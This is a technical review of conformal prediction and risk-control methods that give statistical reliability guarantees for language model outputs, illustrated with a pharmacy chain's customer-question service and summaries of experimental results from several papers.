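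*Conformal Arbitrage* (Overman and Bayati, 2025) applies conformal risk control to language models. A primary model, chosen for low cost or helpfulness, scores the possible answers, and the system keeps those within λ of the top score. If only one remains, the system uses it. Otherwise a more careful "guardian", either another model or a human expert, picks one. The loss is the gap, on the guardian's scores, between the best answer available and the best one kept, so the guarantee is only as good as the guardian's judgement.

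Some natural losses can rise as the system becomes more cautious. If the service withholds more replies, the error rate among those it still gives can go up, because the newly withheld replies may have been correct. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that the formula can then fail almost completely, with an expected loss arbitrarily close to B. Replacing the loss at each setting with the largest loss at that setting or any more cautious one restores the guarantee, but can be very conservative. *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) compares this repair with applying the same correction to the average loss, which gives a lower curve but loses the finite-sample adjustment. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) separates the original proof into two steps, showing that a loss that never rises with caution makes the choice of setting stable, and that stability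 controls the risk. Other stable procedures can therefore have guarantees even when the loss sometimes rises.

### A guarantee for this particular system

A guarantee that holds on average over possible calibration sets may not satisfy a manager who signs a contract for one system, because the chain drew only one of those sets. *Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2021) guarantees, with confidence 1 − δ over the draw of the calibration set, that the error rate of the system in use is at most α.

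Learn Then Test tests, for each candidate setting, the hypothesis that its error rate exceeds α. It computes a *p-value*, here the probability of seeing as few failures as observed, or fewer, if the error rate were exactly α. It rejects the hypothesis and accepts the setting only if the p-value is at most δ.

Suppose the chain tests one setting on 200 questions, with α = 0.1 and δ = 0.05. If the true error rate were 10%, the expected number of failures would be 20. The binomial probability of 12 or fewer failures would be 3.2%, and of 13 or fewer, 5.7%. Only the first is below δ, so the chain certifies the setting with at most 12 failures, or an observed error rate of 6%. Conformal prediction would allow 19 failures on the same 200 questions, because its guarantee doesn't require ruling out an unlucky calibration set.

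The binomial calculation works only when each loss is 0 or 1. For losses that can take any value between 0 and 1, Angelopoulos and colleagues use the Hoeffding–Bentkus bound, which would allow 11 failures in this example. The simpler Hoeffding bound would allow only 2, so the choice of bound can matter more than the quality of the model.

Testing many settings raises the chance that a bad one passes. If the chain tested ten bad settings on separate data, each with a 5% chance of passing, at least one would pass 40% of the time. The *Bonferroni correction* divides δ by the number of settings, which in the example cuts the permitted failures from 12 to 9. *Fixed-sequence testing* keeps the limit at 12. The chain lists the settings in advance, usually from most to least cautious, tests each at the full δ, and stops at the first one that doesn't pass. A bad setting can pass only if the first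 bad one on the list passes, and the chance of that is at most δ.

The chain may then use any setting that passed, even if it chose that setting for performing best on the same data. For the simple threshold on 999 questions, the test allows 84 failures, so the threshold moves from the 900th smallest score to the 915th. This makes some of the returned sets larger, but gives 95% confidence that the chain's own long-run coverage is at least 90%.

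| Method | What it bounds | Condition on the data | Failures allowed in 200 for a 10% limit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Split conformal prediction | Chance of missing the correct answer, averaged over calibration sets | Exchangeable | 19 |
| Conformal risk control | Expected loss, averaged over calibration sets | Exchangeable, with a loss that never rises as the system becomes more cautious | 19, if each loss is 0 or 1 |
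| Learn Then Test | Error rate or expected loss of the system in use, with confidence 1 − δ | Independent draws from one distribution | 12, at δ = 0.05 |

Split conformal prediction works well when a service returns sets and an average guarantee is enough. Conformal risk control is better when failures differ in severity. Learn Then Test is the right choice when the contract covers one particular system, when several settings have to be tuned together, or when the loss isn't monotone in the threshold. All three need calibration data that resemble the questions the system receives in use, a requirement that later sections discuss.

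### Targets that calibration can't reach

If α is below 1/(n+1), the formula for k gives a rank above n, and no such score exists. The usual convention is to set the threshold to infinity and return every possible answer. With 99 examples, this happens for any target above 99% coverage. The customer then receives all four standard replies, which include the correct one but don't indicate which it is. At exactly α = 1/(n+1), the threshold is the largest calibration score, so a single unusual question can determine it.

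More examples don't help if the model never produces an acceptable answer. Li, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Set-Valued Prediction for Large Language Models with Feasibility-Aware Coverage Guarantees*, study systems that draw a fixed number of free-text answers and can return only those. If none of the answers is acceptable for 150 of the 999 calibration questions, even the loosest threshold fails on all 150. The calibration formula adds one more failure for the new question, so the lowest error rate it can guarantee is 15.1%. (The minimum that Li and colleagues define leaves out the extra failure and would be 15.0%, slightly too low for their own selection rule.)

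A system that may abstain has a different limit. Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, considers systems that answer only when a confidence score is high enough, and asks for an error rate of at most α among the answers given. Let μ be the error rate if the system answered everything, and suppose μ is above α. Then it must abstain on at least

(μ − α)/(1 − α)

of the questions. To see why, let p be the share it answers. Errors among the answered questions make up at most αp of the total, and the withheld questions can add at most 1 − p, so μ ≤ αp + (1 − p). Rearranging gives the formula.

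For example, if the pharmacy's model is wrong on 28 of 100 questions and the target is 10%, it must withhold at least 20 answers. In the best case all 20 are wrong, which leaves 8 errors in 80 answers. With a less accurate score, some of the withheld answers are correct, so the model must withhold more than 20. If the loss is at most some M below 1, M replaces the 1 in the formula and the minimum rises.

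This is an impossibility result only for systems meant to answer more often than the formula allows. Kotte acknowledges that the algebra is elementary, but it gives teams a useful check, because they can estimate μ on a few hundred labelled questions before starting calibration.

### How often certification succeeded in practice

Kotte tested six open-weight models with 3 to 72 billion parameters on eight datasets. The tasks were finding names in text, extracting data fields, and answering factual and exam questions. The procedure is a fixed-sequence test in the style of Learn Then Test, with δ = 0.1, although the paper calls it conformal risk control. Combining models, datasets, confidence scores and targets of 5%, 10%, 15% and 20% gave 716 configurations.

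Kotte compared three ways of bounding the error rate. The Hoeffding bound uses only the average loss and the number of examples. The Bernstein bound also uses how much the losses vary, and is tighter when they vary little. The third bound treats each example in turn as a bet that the loss will be below α, starting with a stake of 1. If the true error rate is α or more, the stake has at most a 10% chance of ever growing tenfold, so tenfold growth certifies the setting.

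| Bound | Configurations certified, of 716 | Certified configurations that missed the target on test data, over five random splits |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hoeffding | 51 (7%) | 1 of 261 |
| Bernstein | 72 (10%) | 1 of 361 |
| Betting | 80 (11%) | 1 of 409 |

The certificates were reliable but rare. Data extraction, with an average error rate of 3%, passed easily. On Natural Questions, a set of real Google queries, the models were wrong 80% of the time. To meet a 10% error target, they would have had to abstain on at least 78% of the questions, and no configuration was certified even at a 20% target. At targets of 25% and above, the Hoeffding bound certified more configurations than the Bernstein bound, so neither is always better.

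Kotte attributes the failures mainly to the gap between the models' error rates and the targets, but that can't be the whole explanation. The 72-billion-parameter model had a 24% error rate on one of the name-finding datasets, so in principle it could have met a 10% target by abstaining on 15.6% of inputs, yet it was never certified at that target. Only two confidence scores were available for it, and on that dataset they barely separated good outputs from bad ones across the other models. Agreement between ten repeated answers worked much better on most tasks, but Kotte didn't compute it for the largest model.

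The choice of bound also ruled out some certificates. Each exam dataset had 400 questions, of which 240 went to calibration. Even if a model had answered all 240 correctly, the Hoeffding bound would have put its error rate at up to 7.9%, so it could not have certified any model at 5%. An exact binomial test needs only 45 correct answers out of 45 to certify 5% at the same confidence. In an additional check, the Hoeffding–Bentkus bound had 6 misses among 479 certified configurations over the five splits. It certified more configurations than any of the three main bounds, and its miss rate was still far below the permitted 10%. Kotte kept the stricter bounds for the headline results because of their near-perfect record, but a pharmacy that has already accepted a 10% risk of a wrong certificate would gain little from the extra caution and would lose usable settings.

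## Producing a set of answers that contains an acceptable one

The pharmacy's service was easy to calibrate when it chose among four standard replies, because it could score all four and return those under the threshold. But customers' real questions need free-text answers, and there are far too many possible answers to score them all. A model with a vocabulary of 50,000 word fragments can produce about 10²³⁵ different answers of 50 fragments each.

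Free text also allows many acceptable wordings. "Take it with food" and "take it at mealtimes" are the same advice, and the model splits its probability among these and hundreds of other versions. The exact sentence a pharmacist wrote may therefore get a tiny probability even when the model reliably gives the right advice. A set that included every string at least that probable would be far too long to read.

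The contract requires only that the set contain one answer the pharmacists would accept. A system can meet this requirement by sampling several answers from the model and returning some of them, as long as calibration determines when to stop sampling and which answers to keep.

### Why covering the next word is not enough

Calibrating one word at a time would avoid listing answers, because the vocabulary is finite. Ravfogel, Goldberg and Goldberger (2023), in *Conformal Nucleus Sampling*, tried this with nucleus sampling, a common method that draws the next word from the smallest group of words whose probabilities add up to more than a chosen p. If the model's probabilities were accurate, a group with p = 0.9 would contain the word a human writer used next about 90% of the time. They tested Meta's OPT models, with 125 million to 30 billion parameters, on 10,000 sentences from Wikipedia, and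 the groups contained the writer's word too rarely. The models were most overconfident where they seemed most certain, and larger models were slightly worse. Ravfogel and colleagues then used conformal prediction to choose a new p for each level of certainty, which left the quality of the generated text about the same. Words within a sentence aren't exchangeable, so they repeated the calibration with a single word from each sentence and got similar results.

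A 90% rate per word guarantees little about a whole answer. If the groups for 50 words each had an independent 90% chance of containing the human writer's word, all 50 would contain it only 0.5% of the time. Reaching 90% for the whole text would require 99.8% per word. Even that wouldn't ensure an acceptable answer, because the model draws one word at random from each group and may draw a wrong one. From then on it continues from its own text, whereas the calibration data was all human text. A good answer may also share few words with the human's.

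### Sampling until the set is good enough

Quach, Fisch and colleagues (2023), in *Conformal Language Modeling*, calibrate the sampling procedure itself. It works as follows:

1. Start with an empty set.
2. Draw an answer from the model.
3. If the answer's quality score is below the quality threshold, discard it and return to step 2.
4. If it is too similar to an answer already in the set, discard it and return to step 2.
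5. Otherwise, add it to the set.
6. If confidence in the set has reached the stopping threshold, return the set. If not, return to step 2.

The procedure also stops when it has used up its budget, which was 20 draws in all their experiments, and returns whatever it has.

The quality score is the probability the model assigned to the answer, adjusted for length so that long answers don't automatically score badly. ROUGE-L measures similarity by how many words two texts share in the same order. To measure confidence in the set, Quach and colleagues tried the number of draws so far, the best quality score in the set, and the sum of the quality scores.

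Suppose the pharmacy uses the sum, with a quality threshold of 0.2 and a stopping threshold of 1. The first answer scores 0.5 and goes into the set. The second repeats it almost word for word, and the third scores only 0.1, so the procedure discards both. The fourth scores 0.6 and brings the sum to 1.1, so the procedure stops after four draws with a set of two answers.

In a toy case from the paper, each draw is acceptable with a known probability p, independently of the others, so k draws all fail with probability (1 − p)^k, which falls as k grows. With p = 0.3, six draws all fail 11.8% of the time and seven draws 8.2%, so seven are enough to keep the error rate at or below 10%.

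Real questions differ in difficulty, which makes the problem much harder. Suppose p is 0.55 for half the questions and 0.05 for the other half. The average is still 0.3, but seven draws now fail 35% of the time, almost always on the hard half. Getting the failure rate below 10% would take 32 draws, which is more than the budget allows. Nobody knows p for a new question, so Quach and colleagues must find the thresholds from labelled examples.

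"Conformal Language Modeling" uses Learn Then Test to set three thresholds at once, for quality, similarity and stopping. It runs the procedure on the calibration prompts with each combination of thresholds and counts the sets with no acceptable answer. It uses part of the data to find combinations that offer a good trade-off between failures, set size and wasted draws, meaning draws made after an acceptable answer has appeared, and to order them. It then tests the combinations in that order on the rest of the data. Among those that pass, it picks the one with the lowest combined measure of set size and wasted draws.

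With confidence 1 − δ over the calibration data, at least a fraction 1 − α of future sets will contain an acceptable answer. Learn Then Test needs independent prompts, so this guarantee doesn't cover later turns in a conversation, where each prompt depends on the earlier ones.

### What the experiments showed, and who judged the answers

Quach and colleagues tested the method on three tasks with models that are now long out of date:

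| Task | Model | An answer counts as acceptable if |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Writing reports on chest X-rays | An image encoder with GPT-2 small | Another program, CheXbert, gives it the same labels for 14 conditions as the radiologist's report |
| Summarising news articles | T5-XL, about 3 billion parameters | Its ROUGE-L score against a human summary is at least 0.35 |
| Answering trivia questions (TriviaQA) | LLaMA-13B | It matches a listed answer exactly, ignoring case, articles and punctuation |

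They ran 100 trials on each task with δ = 0.05, each time using 30% of the data to set the thresholds and the rest to measure the results. The average failure rate was often close to the target and never exceeded it. On TriviaQA, using the model's probabilities to decide when to stop gave sets less than half as large as those from counting draws, averaged over the targets. For summaries and X-ray reports, counting draws gave sets of competitive size.

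These guarantees are only as good as the admission functions. In one X-ray example, the radiologist saw scarring at the top of both lungs and the base of the left one. The procedure stopped at a report that described scarring at the top of the right lung and otherwise clear lungs. CheXbert accepted it because its labels don't distinguish left from right.

The rule for summaries could be too strict as well as too lenient. For an article about boat debris off the Oregon coast, the procedure made 19 draws and returned eight summaries, but only the last counted as acceptable. That summary said that a section of boat found there was suspected to come from the 2011 Japanese tsunami, and that biologists thought the environmental threat was small. The first summary said nearly the same thing in a slightly different order. A human judge would probably have accepted both, so the set was better than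 the rule indicated, and the procedure could have stopped sooner.

Quach and colleagues prove that a guarantee calibrated with an automatic rule also holds for the true standard if the rule accepts only answers that the standard would accept, because there can then be no more real failures than the rule counted. Exact matching nearly meets this condition but produces larger sets. CheXbert clearly violates the condition. The safest admission function is a human expert, and the pharmacy has experts, but its pharmacists would have to mark 19,980 answers to cover 20 answers to each of 999 questions.

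### Fewer answers to mark

Kladny, Schölkopf and Muehlebach (2024), in *Conformal Generative Modeling with Improved Sample Efficiency through Sequential Greedy Filtering*, reduce that work with a method they call SCOPE-Gen. It generates a set of answers, then removes near-duplicates, then removes low-quality answers. The final set contains an acceptable answer only if the model generated one and neither filter removed the last one. The overall success rate is therefore a product:

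P(final set succeeds) = P(generation succeeds) × P(first filter keeps an acceptable answer) × P(second filter keeps an acceptable answer),

where each filter's probability is conditional on success up to that point. For example, rates of 95%, 98% and 97% give 90.3% overall. Each factor depends on a single threshold, so ordinary conformal prediction can set it, using a separate part of the calibration data for each. The expert can stop marking at the first acceptable answer, because only the number and quality of the answers up to that point affect the score.

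Kladny and colleagues compared the two methods on the same kinds of task, with 600 calibration examples, a 30% error rate and 300 repetitions. They used automatic admission functions and, for TriviaQA, a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model.

| Task | Method | Answers checked per calibration question | Average set size | Calibrations that failed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TriviaQA | Quach and colleagues | 6.6 | 2.0 | 0% |
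| TriviaQA | SCOPE-Gen | 2.9 | 1.2 | 0% |
| News summaries | Quach and colleagues | 20 | 6.7 | 2% |
| News summaries | SCOPE-Gen | 3.5 | 3.7 | 6% |
| X-ray reports | Quach and colleagues | 20 | 14.4 | 24% |
| X-ray reports | SCOPE-Gen | 4.2 | 7.4 | 20% |

At SCOPE-Gen's rates, the pharmacists would have roughly 3,000 to 4,000 answers to mark instead of 19,980. SCOPE-Gen's smaller sets are probably due partly to its weaker guarantee, which holds only on average over calibration sets. To compare the two methods, Kladny and colleagues converted Quach and colleagues' stronger guarantee into a bound on the average error rate. For instance, a 26% error rate with 95% confidence implies an average error rate of at most 29.7%, so the older method had to aim below 30% to guarantee a 30% average.

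The X-ray results show that a valid guarantee can be of little use when the model is weak. A doctor would have had to read 7 to 14 draft reports to have a 70% chance that one of them matched the radiologist's labels, and in at least a fifth of calibrations the chance was below 70%.

### When the model never produces an acceptable answer

Calibrations fail mainly because, for some questions, none of the model's sampled answers is acceptable. As the previous section showed, if 150 of 999 questions are like this, no error rate below 15.1% can be guaranteed. For a target that low, the method of Quach and colleagues finds no combination of thresholds that passes, so it offers no guarantee. SCOPE-Gen gives each question without an acceptable answer an infinite score and rejects the calibration if there are too many such questions.

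The problem persists in newer models. In *Matchability-Aware Conformal Prediction for Open-Ended Language Model Generation*, Azizi (2026) found that coverage averaged only 65% across 30 combinations of datasets and models with 4 to 32 billion parameters. Azizi also trained a classifier to predict from the question alone whether the model would produce the reference answer. Coverage rose to 74% among the questions it marked as answerable. If the classifier is wrong about a share ρ of these questions, coverage among them cannot exceed 1 − ρ, so a target of 90% requires ρ to be at most 10%.

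Li and colleagues first estimate the lowest achievable error rate, then calibrate only for targets above it. They tested this on six datasets, including medical exam questions and questions about company finances, with five models of 3 to 14 billion parameters and 20 draws per question. Coverage met the target or came very close when the target error rate was above the limit, and usually fell short when it was below. Extra draws lowered the limit by less and less, as the toy case with easy and hard questions would suggest. In that case, a few draws cover nearly all the easy questions, and further progress depends on the hard ones.

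The limit also depends on the rule for marking answers. Li and colleagues counted an answer as acceptable if a program rated it similar enough to the reference, and the limit moved when they changed the required similarity. A supplier could therefore make an impossible contract look possible by choosing a lenient marking rule, which is a good reason to specify the rule in the contract.

*MiRD* (2026) separately bounds the risk that sampling produces no acceptable answer and the risk that selection then drops all the acceptable ones. If the first risk is at most 6%, and the second is at most 4% when sampling has succeeded, the total is at most 9.8%. The pharmacy can use the separate bounds to decide whether to reduce the first risk with more draws or a better model, or the second with a better score.

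**Adding the right answer.** *COPU* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) adds the reference answer to the candidates whenever the model fails to produce it. With a 90% target, coverage ranged from 87% to 97% across six models and four datasets, and sets averaged one to five answers. But *COPU* does this for the test questions too, and a live service has no reference answer to add. If the pharmacy's model never mentions a particular warning, its set would contain that warning in testing only because a pharmacist had supplied it. The method can help compare how uncertain different models are on labelled questions, but it can't give a customer a set with 90% coverage.

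**Admitting that the answer may be missing.** *Conformal Prediction Beyond the Seen* (Noorani, Kiyani and colleagues, 2025) lets a set include the label "Everything Else", which stands for all the answers the model did not produce. A set with this label always counts as covering the right answer, so every target can be met, but some of the sets give the user no information. For the pharmacy, the label would amount to "ask a pharmacist".

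To keep such sets rare, Noorani and colleagues estimate the *missing mass*, the probability that the right answer has not yet appeared. They start from the Good–Turing estimate, which is based on the share of draws that produced an answer seen only once. If four of ten draws gave answers that appeared only once, the next draw has roughly a 40% chance of being new. They keep drawing while another draw would reduce this probability substantially. But the estimate describes what the model might still say, so a model that gives the same wrong answer ten times has an estimated missing mass of zero. Calibration on labelled questions still keeps the coverage guarantee valid, by adding the label more often if the estimates are misleading.

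*Conformal Language Modeling via Posterior Sampling* (Emmenegger, Olausson and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that returns one answer or abstains, instead of returning a set. The system draws 20 answers, has another language model rate its confidence in each claim, and multiplies the ratings to score the whole answer. It then picks at random among the answers whose scores pass a calibrated threshold and the option to abstain. In the experiments, abstaining starts with 10% of the weight, and the 20 answers share the other 90%. The system therefore abstains 10% of the time if all 20 answers pass, 31% of the time if five pass, and always if none pass.

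The method guarantees an expected loss of at most α, where the loss reflects false claims in the answer and is zero if the system abstains. The finite-sample proof applies when the system draws 20 answers to the new question and picks among them in this way. If the system instead samples directly from the model's full range of high-scoring answers, the guarantee holds only in the limit as the number of draws per calibration question grows.

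Emmenegger and colleagues used Llama 3.3 with 70 billion parameters to write 682 biographies and solve 500 competition-style mathematics problems, and GPT-5.4 to label the claims. The error rate stayed within the target on both tasks. Compared with a method that deletes doubtful claims from a finished answer, their method gave more complete mathematical solutions at high targets, because deleting one step can ruin a proof. On biographies, GPT-5.4 rated their method's output lower overall because it scored heavily cut biographies above refusals. The biographies their method did write were also slightly more likely to contain false claims, which the guarantee allows because it averages over abstentions too. *Geometry-Calibrated Conformal Abstention for Language Models* (2026) argues that users need the error rate among the answers they actually receive, which the next section discusses.

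| Method | What the user receives | What the guarantee promises | When no draw is acceptable |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Quach and colleagues | A set | Coverage of at least 1 − α, with confidence 1 − δ in this calibration | Too many such questions leave no valid thresholds |
| Kladny and colleagues | A set | Coverage of at least 1 − α, averaged over calibrations | Too many such questions void the calibration |
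| Li and colleagues | A set | The same average coverage, for targets above the estimated limit | Each such question raises the limit |
| Wang and colleagues | Nothing usable in a live service | Average coverage on labelled questions | The method inserts the reference answer |
| Noorani and colleagues | A set, sometimes with "Everything Else" | Average coverage for any target | The set succeeds only if it includes the label |
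| Emmenegger and colleagues | One answer or an abstention | Average loss of at most α, with abstentions counted as harmless | The system should abstain, if the scores are good |

For the pharmacy, the "Everything Else" label seems the best fit among the methods that return sets, because a pharmacist is available to take the questions the model can't answer. The chain would still want to know how often the label appears, because if it appears on half of all questions, the service saves the pharmacists much less work than a figure of 90% suggests.

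### Using a set with one good answer in it

The coverage guarantee doesn't extend to a set's highest-scoring answer, which Li and colleagues suggest showing to the customer to make sets as convenient as single answers. In the example about the boat, the one accepted summary had the second-lowest score of the eight. In another example from Quach and colleagues, on hormone therapy for cancer, a rejected summary scored 0.91 and an accepted one 0.51. A chain that wants to show only the top answer should measure how often pharmacists accept it, and write a contract for that rate.

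A set is much more useful to someone who can recognise a good answer. A pharmacist can check three drafts against the leaflet and send the best one, which is probably faster than writing a reply from scratch. The pharmacist must be free to reject all three, since one set in ten may contain nothing acceptable. When a program can check the answers, as with code that must pass tests, checking takes almost no effort and even a set of 20 may be useful. A later section covers what happens to the guarantee when another component chooses from the set.

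Merging similar answers leaves less to read. Li and colleagues first choose the set, then merge answers that a program rates as more than 0.9 similar. However, "take one tablet every four hours" and "take four tablets every hour" share nearly all their words, and merging them could keep the wrong one. Quach and colleagues include the removal of similar answers in their calibration, so their guarantee accounts for such errors.

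A larger set usually means that the model is less certain, so the chain could send questions with large sets to its most experienced pharmacists.

Quach and colleagues also calibrate a separate threshold for sentences, so that the system can highlight those with the highest confidence scores. With confidence 1 − δ, for at least a chosen share of prompts, all the highlighted sentences are correct. In the X-ray example, the system highlighted several normal findings that matched the radiologist's report and did not highlight the sentence about scarring in the right lung.

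Even without that extra step, the pharmacy chain can use the coverage guarantee to help its customers. Its pharmacists accept an answer only if it agrees with the leaflet and omits no relevant warning. If the set contains such an answer, any statement that appears in every answer must agree with the leaflet, because the acceptable answer includes it. A list of all the warnings in the set must also include every relevant one. If coverage is 90%, both facts hold for at least 90% of questions, and the chain doesn't need to know which answer is acceptable. The combined list may also contain warnings that don't apply, and a false warning could lead a customer to stop taking a medicine they need, so the chain would do better to have a pharmacist read the list before sending it out.

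## Returning a single answer by removing claims or abstaining

A customer who asks about ibuprofen wants one answer, not a set of drafts that includes a good one. A service can make a single answer more reliable by deleting its lowest-confidence statements, or by abstaining when its confidence in the whole answer is low. Both methods reduce errors by giving the customer less information, so the guarantee means little without a measure of how much the customer still receives.

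### A vague answer as a large set

*Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees* (Mohri and Hashimoto, 2024) treats a single answer as a prediction set, which consists of all statements that entail the answer. One statement *entails* another if the second must be true whenever the first is. For example, "Abraham Lincoln was born at Sinking Spring Farm in Hodgenville, Kentucky" entails "Abraham Lincoln was born in Kentucky." An answer is correct exactly when its set contains the truth.

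Making an answer less specific enlarges the set of statements that entail it. Suppose a model writes that Lincoln was born in Louisville, Kentucky. Only statements that place his birth in Louisville entail this, so the set does not contain the truth. If the model writes only "in Kentucky", the set also includes the true statement that he was born in Hodgenville, so the answer is correct. Every statement entails an answer that makes no claims, so the set for that answer always contains the truth.

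The system produces a series of less and less specific answers, without having to list these sets. Calibration determines how far along the series it must go to be correct at the chosen rate. Mohri and Hashimoto call the resulting guarantee *conformal factuality*.

### Filtering the claims in an answer

The simplest way to make an answer less specific is to delete claims from it. The method works as follows:

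1. A language model splits each calibration answer into separate claims and gives each claim a confidence value.
2. A person marks each claim true or false.
3. The answer's score is the threshold above which no false claim survives, which is the highest confidence among its false claims.
4. The calibrated threshold is the usual conformal quantile of these scores.
5. For a new question, the system splits the answer and rates its claims in the same way, deletes every claim whose confidence is not above the threshold, and merges the rest into a new text.

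The most useful confidence values that Mohri and Hashimoto tried came from having the model answer the question five more times. The confidence in a claim depends on how many of these answers support it.

Suppose the pharmacy uses ten extra answers, and one of its 999 calibration answers contains these five claims:

| Claim | Confidence | Agrees with the leaflet? | Kept at a threshold of 0.65? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
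| Ibuprofen relieves pain and fever | 1.0 | Yes | Yes |
| Take it with food | 0.9 | Yes | Yes |
| It can raise blood pressure | 0.7 | Yes | Yes |
| It is safe with any blood-pressure tablet | 0.6 | No | No |
| Do not take it if you have had a stomach ulcer | 0.4 | Yes | No |

The only false claim has a confidence of 0.6, so the answer's score is 0.6. An answer with no false claims gets the lowest possible score. If the calibrated threshold for α = 0.1 is 0.65, a customer would see only the first three claims of this answer. The filter would remove the dangerous statement about blood-pressure tablets, but also the true warning about ulcers.

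By the same rank argument as before, a new answer's score is at or below the threshold with probability at least 90%. When it is, every remaining claim is true. The 90% applies to the whole answer, so an answer with one false claim among twenty counts as a failure. Mohri and Hashimoto also describe a weaker guarantee that requires only a chosen share of the remaining claims to be true, but it allowed them to keep only slightly more claims.

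The pharmacists have to mark each claim only once, because whether a shortened answer is true depends only on whether its claims are true. This assumes that the merging step adds and removes nothing. Mohri and Hashimoto used GPT-4 for that step, so a service should check the merged text as well.

### What filtering did to GPT-4's answers

Mohri and Hashimoto tested the method on GPT-4, with 50 inputs from each of three datasets: requests for short biographies (FActScore), Google queries (Natural Questions) and mathematics problems (MATH). They labeled the claims themselves because they had found extensive errors in crowd workers' labels from earlier studies. If they could not verify a claim, they counted it as false.

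The introduction and the results section of their paper give slightly different figures for the share of answers with no false claim:

| Dataset | Before and after, in the introduction | Change, in the results section | Claims removed, in the results section |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Biographies | 30% to 80% | About 25% to 80% | About half |
| Google queries | 78% to 93% | Up about 15 points | About a quarter |
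| Mathematics | 75% to 95% | Up about 15 points | About 10% |

The two sets of figures differ most for mathematics, where the gain is 20 points in one and 15 in the other. They may refer to different targets, since a stricter target removes more claims. The gains in both sets were large for 2024, though GPT-4's starting rates are a poor guide to current models.

To check the guarantee, Mohri and Hashimoto split each dataset in half at random 1,000 times, setting the threshold on one half and measuring correctness on the other. Average correctness followed the target closely, but individual splits varied with a standard deviation of about 0.09. Most of this variation is expected with only 25 answers in each half. For an 80% target, the Beta distribution described earlier gives a standard deviation of nearly 0.08 from calibration alone, and measuring correctness on the test half adds more.

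The filter shortened most of the biographies without deleting them entirely. At an 80% target, it typically removed about half the claims in each one. In a mathematics problem about finding the sum of three powers of the imaginary unit *i*, GPT-4 evaluated one power incorrectly. The filter deleted that step and the final answer, leaving the user with the two correct values.

### When deleting a step breaks the argument

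Removing a claim can make a proof impossible to follow, even where a similar cut would leave a biography readable. *Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality* (Rubin-Toles, Gambhir and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a model finds two expressions for the slope of a line, sets them equal and solves for an unknown. Claim filtering deleted the second expression but kept the step that sets "these" equal. That step contains no false statement, but a reader can't tell where one side of the equation came from.

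Their stricter standard, *coherent factuality*, requires each claim to follow from earlier claims, the question and accepted background knowledge. GPT-4o first draws a graph of which claims depend on which. At each possible threshold, the method deletes the risky claims, then any claim that depends on a deleted one. An answer with ten claims has at most eleven possible versions, including the empty one. Conformal prediction then sets the threshold using judgements of whether these versions are coherent. If people judge the versions directly, the guarantee holds even when the graphs are poor, though the method may then delete more than it needs to.

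On problems from MATH, 90% of the filtered answers were coherent and correct, and they kept about 80% of the original claims. Ordinary claim filtering fell short of its targets when answers had to be both coherent and correct. Rubin-Toles and colleagues also tried filtering claims first and then deleting the unsupported steps. This produced coherent answers but exceeded the target, so it removed more than the user's target required.

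The coherent versions were also more useful as starting points. When GPT had to complete a filtered solution, its error rate fell from 28% to 10% with coherent filtering at α = 0.05, but only to 26% with ordinary filtering. At α = 0.15 the rates were closer, at 14% with coherent filtering and 19% with ordinary filtering. The graphs are the method's weak point because GPT-4o struggled to draw them for long solutions and produced nonsensical ones for biographies, where the facts don't follow from each other in any fixed order.

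*Conformal Certification of Reasoning Trace Prefixes* (Cheung, Veeraraghavan and colleagues, 2026) avoids the graph by keeping only the beginning of an argument. Its method, CROP, gives each step a risk score and stops just before the first step whose score exceeds a threshold. Raising the threshold never shortens the part CROP keeps, so it never lowers the chance of including an error, and conformal risk control applies. With 999 labelled solutions and α = 0.05, CROP takes the highest threshold at which at most 49 of the kept beginnings contain an error.

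One example of CROP shows why the order of steps matters. A boy has 90 cards, loses 8 and buys 14, and the task is to find the chance of drawing a particular type. The model left out the 8 lost cards and wrote a new total of 104 instead of 96. That step had a risk score of 0.473, above the threshold of 0.156, so CROP kept only the steps before it. The final answer, 31%, was wrong because of this mistake, but it had a risk score of 0.000. A filter that applied the same threshold to each step separately would have kept it. A second model continued from the steps CROP kept and reached the right answer, 33%.

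CROP's main competitor is a rule that keeps either a whole solution or none of it. With both calibrated to a 5% risk, CROP kept 97.2% of steps on an arithmetic dataset, while the all-or-nothing rule kept 95.8%. On grade-school word problems, CROP kept 81.6% of steps and the all-or-nothing rule kept 77.9%, but the confidence intervals overlap. CROP kept no steps for 6.4% of the word problems.

Cheung and colleagues then gave the kept steps to four other models to finish. In five of eight combinations of model and dataset, this produced more correct answers than the best alternative input, by up to 5.5 percentage points. In the other three, it produced slightly fewer. The benefit depended on where CROP cut the solution. When the original solution was wrong and CROP kept an erroneous step, the second model was right 20 percentage points less often than when it saw only the question. The guarantee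 limits how often CROP keeps an erroneous step, but it doesn't cover the second model's final answer.

### True answers that are no use

GPT-4's biography of a Colombian high jumper had so many claims removed that the merged text only expressed uncertainty and recommended a search engine. Because the text contains no false claim, *conformal factuality* counts it as a success, just as it would a full and accurate biography.

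Rehman and Yeh (2026), in *Conformal Factuality Control for Multi-Hop Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, measured how often filtering leaves an answer empty. They filtered answers from systems that search for evidence several times before writing, using Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-4o-mini on three question-answering datasets. At a 95% target, 95.8% to 97.2% of the filtered answers had no unsupported claim, compared with 56% to 76% before filtering. But only 10% to 51% of the filtered answers were not empty, depending on the model and dataset.

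A newer model did not solve the problem. In a follow-up, Rehman and Yeh (2026), in *Adaptive Retrieval, Selective Answers*, let the model decide when to search again, and tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna alongside Llama. At the 95% target, between 17% and 60% of answers were non-empty. Among those, 89% to 96% were fully supported. The lowest figures of both kinds came from GPT-6 Luna on Natural Questions. Their formula for the overall rate is

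P(no unsupported claim) = 1 − P(non-empty) + P(non-empty) × P(no unsupported claim given non-empty).

This gives 1 − 0.172 + 0.172 × 0.891, or about 98%, for GPT-6 Luna on Natural Questions. The system exceeded its 95% target, but 83% of users would have received nothing, and about one in nine of the rest would have received an unsupported claim.

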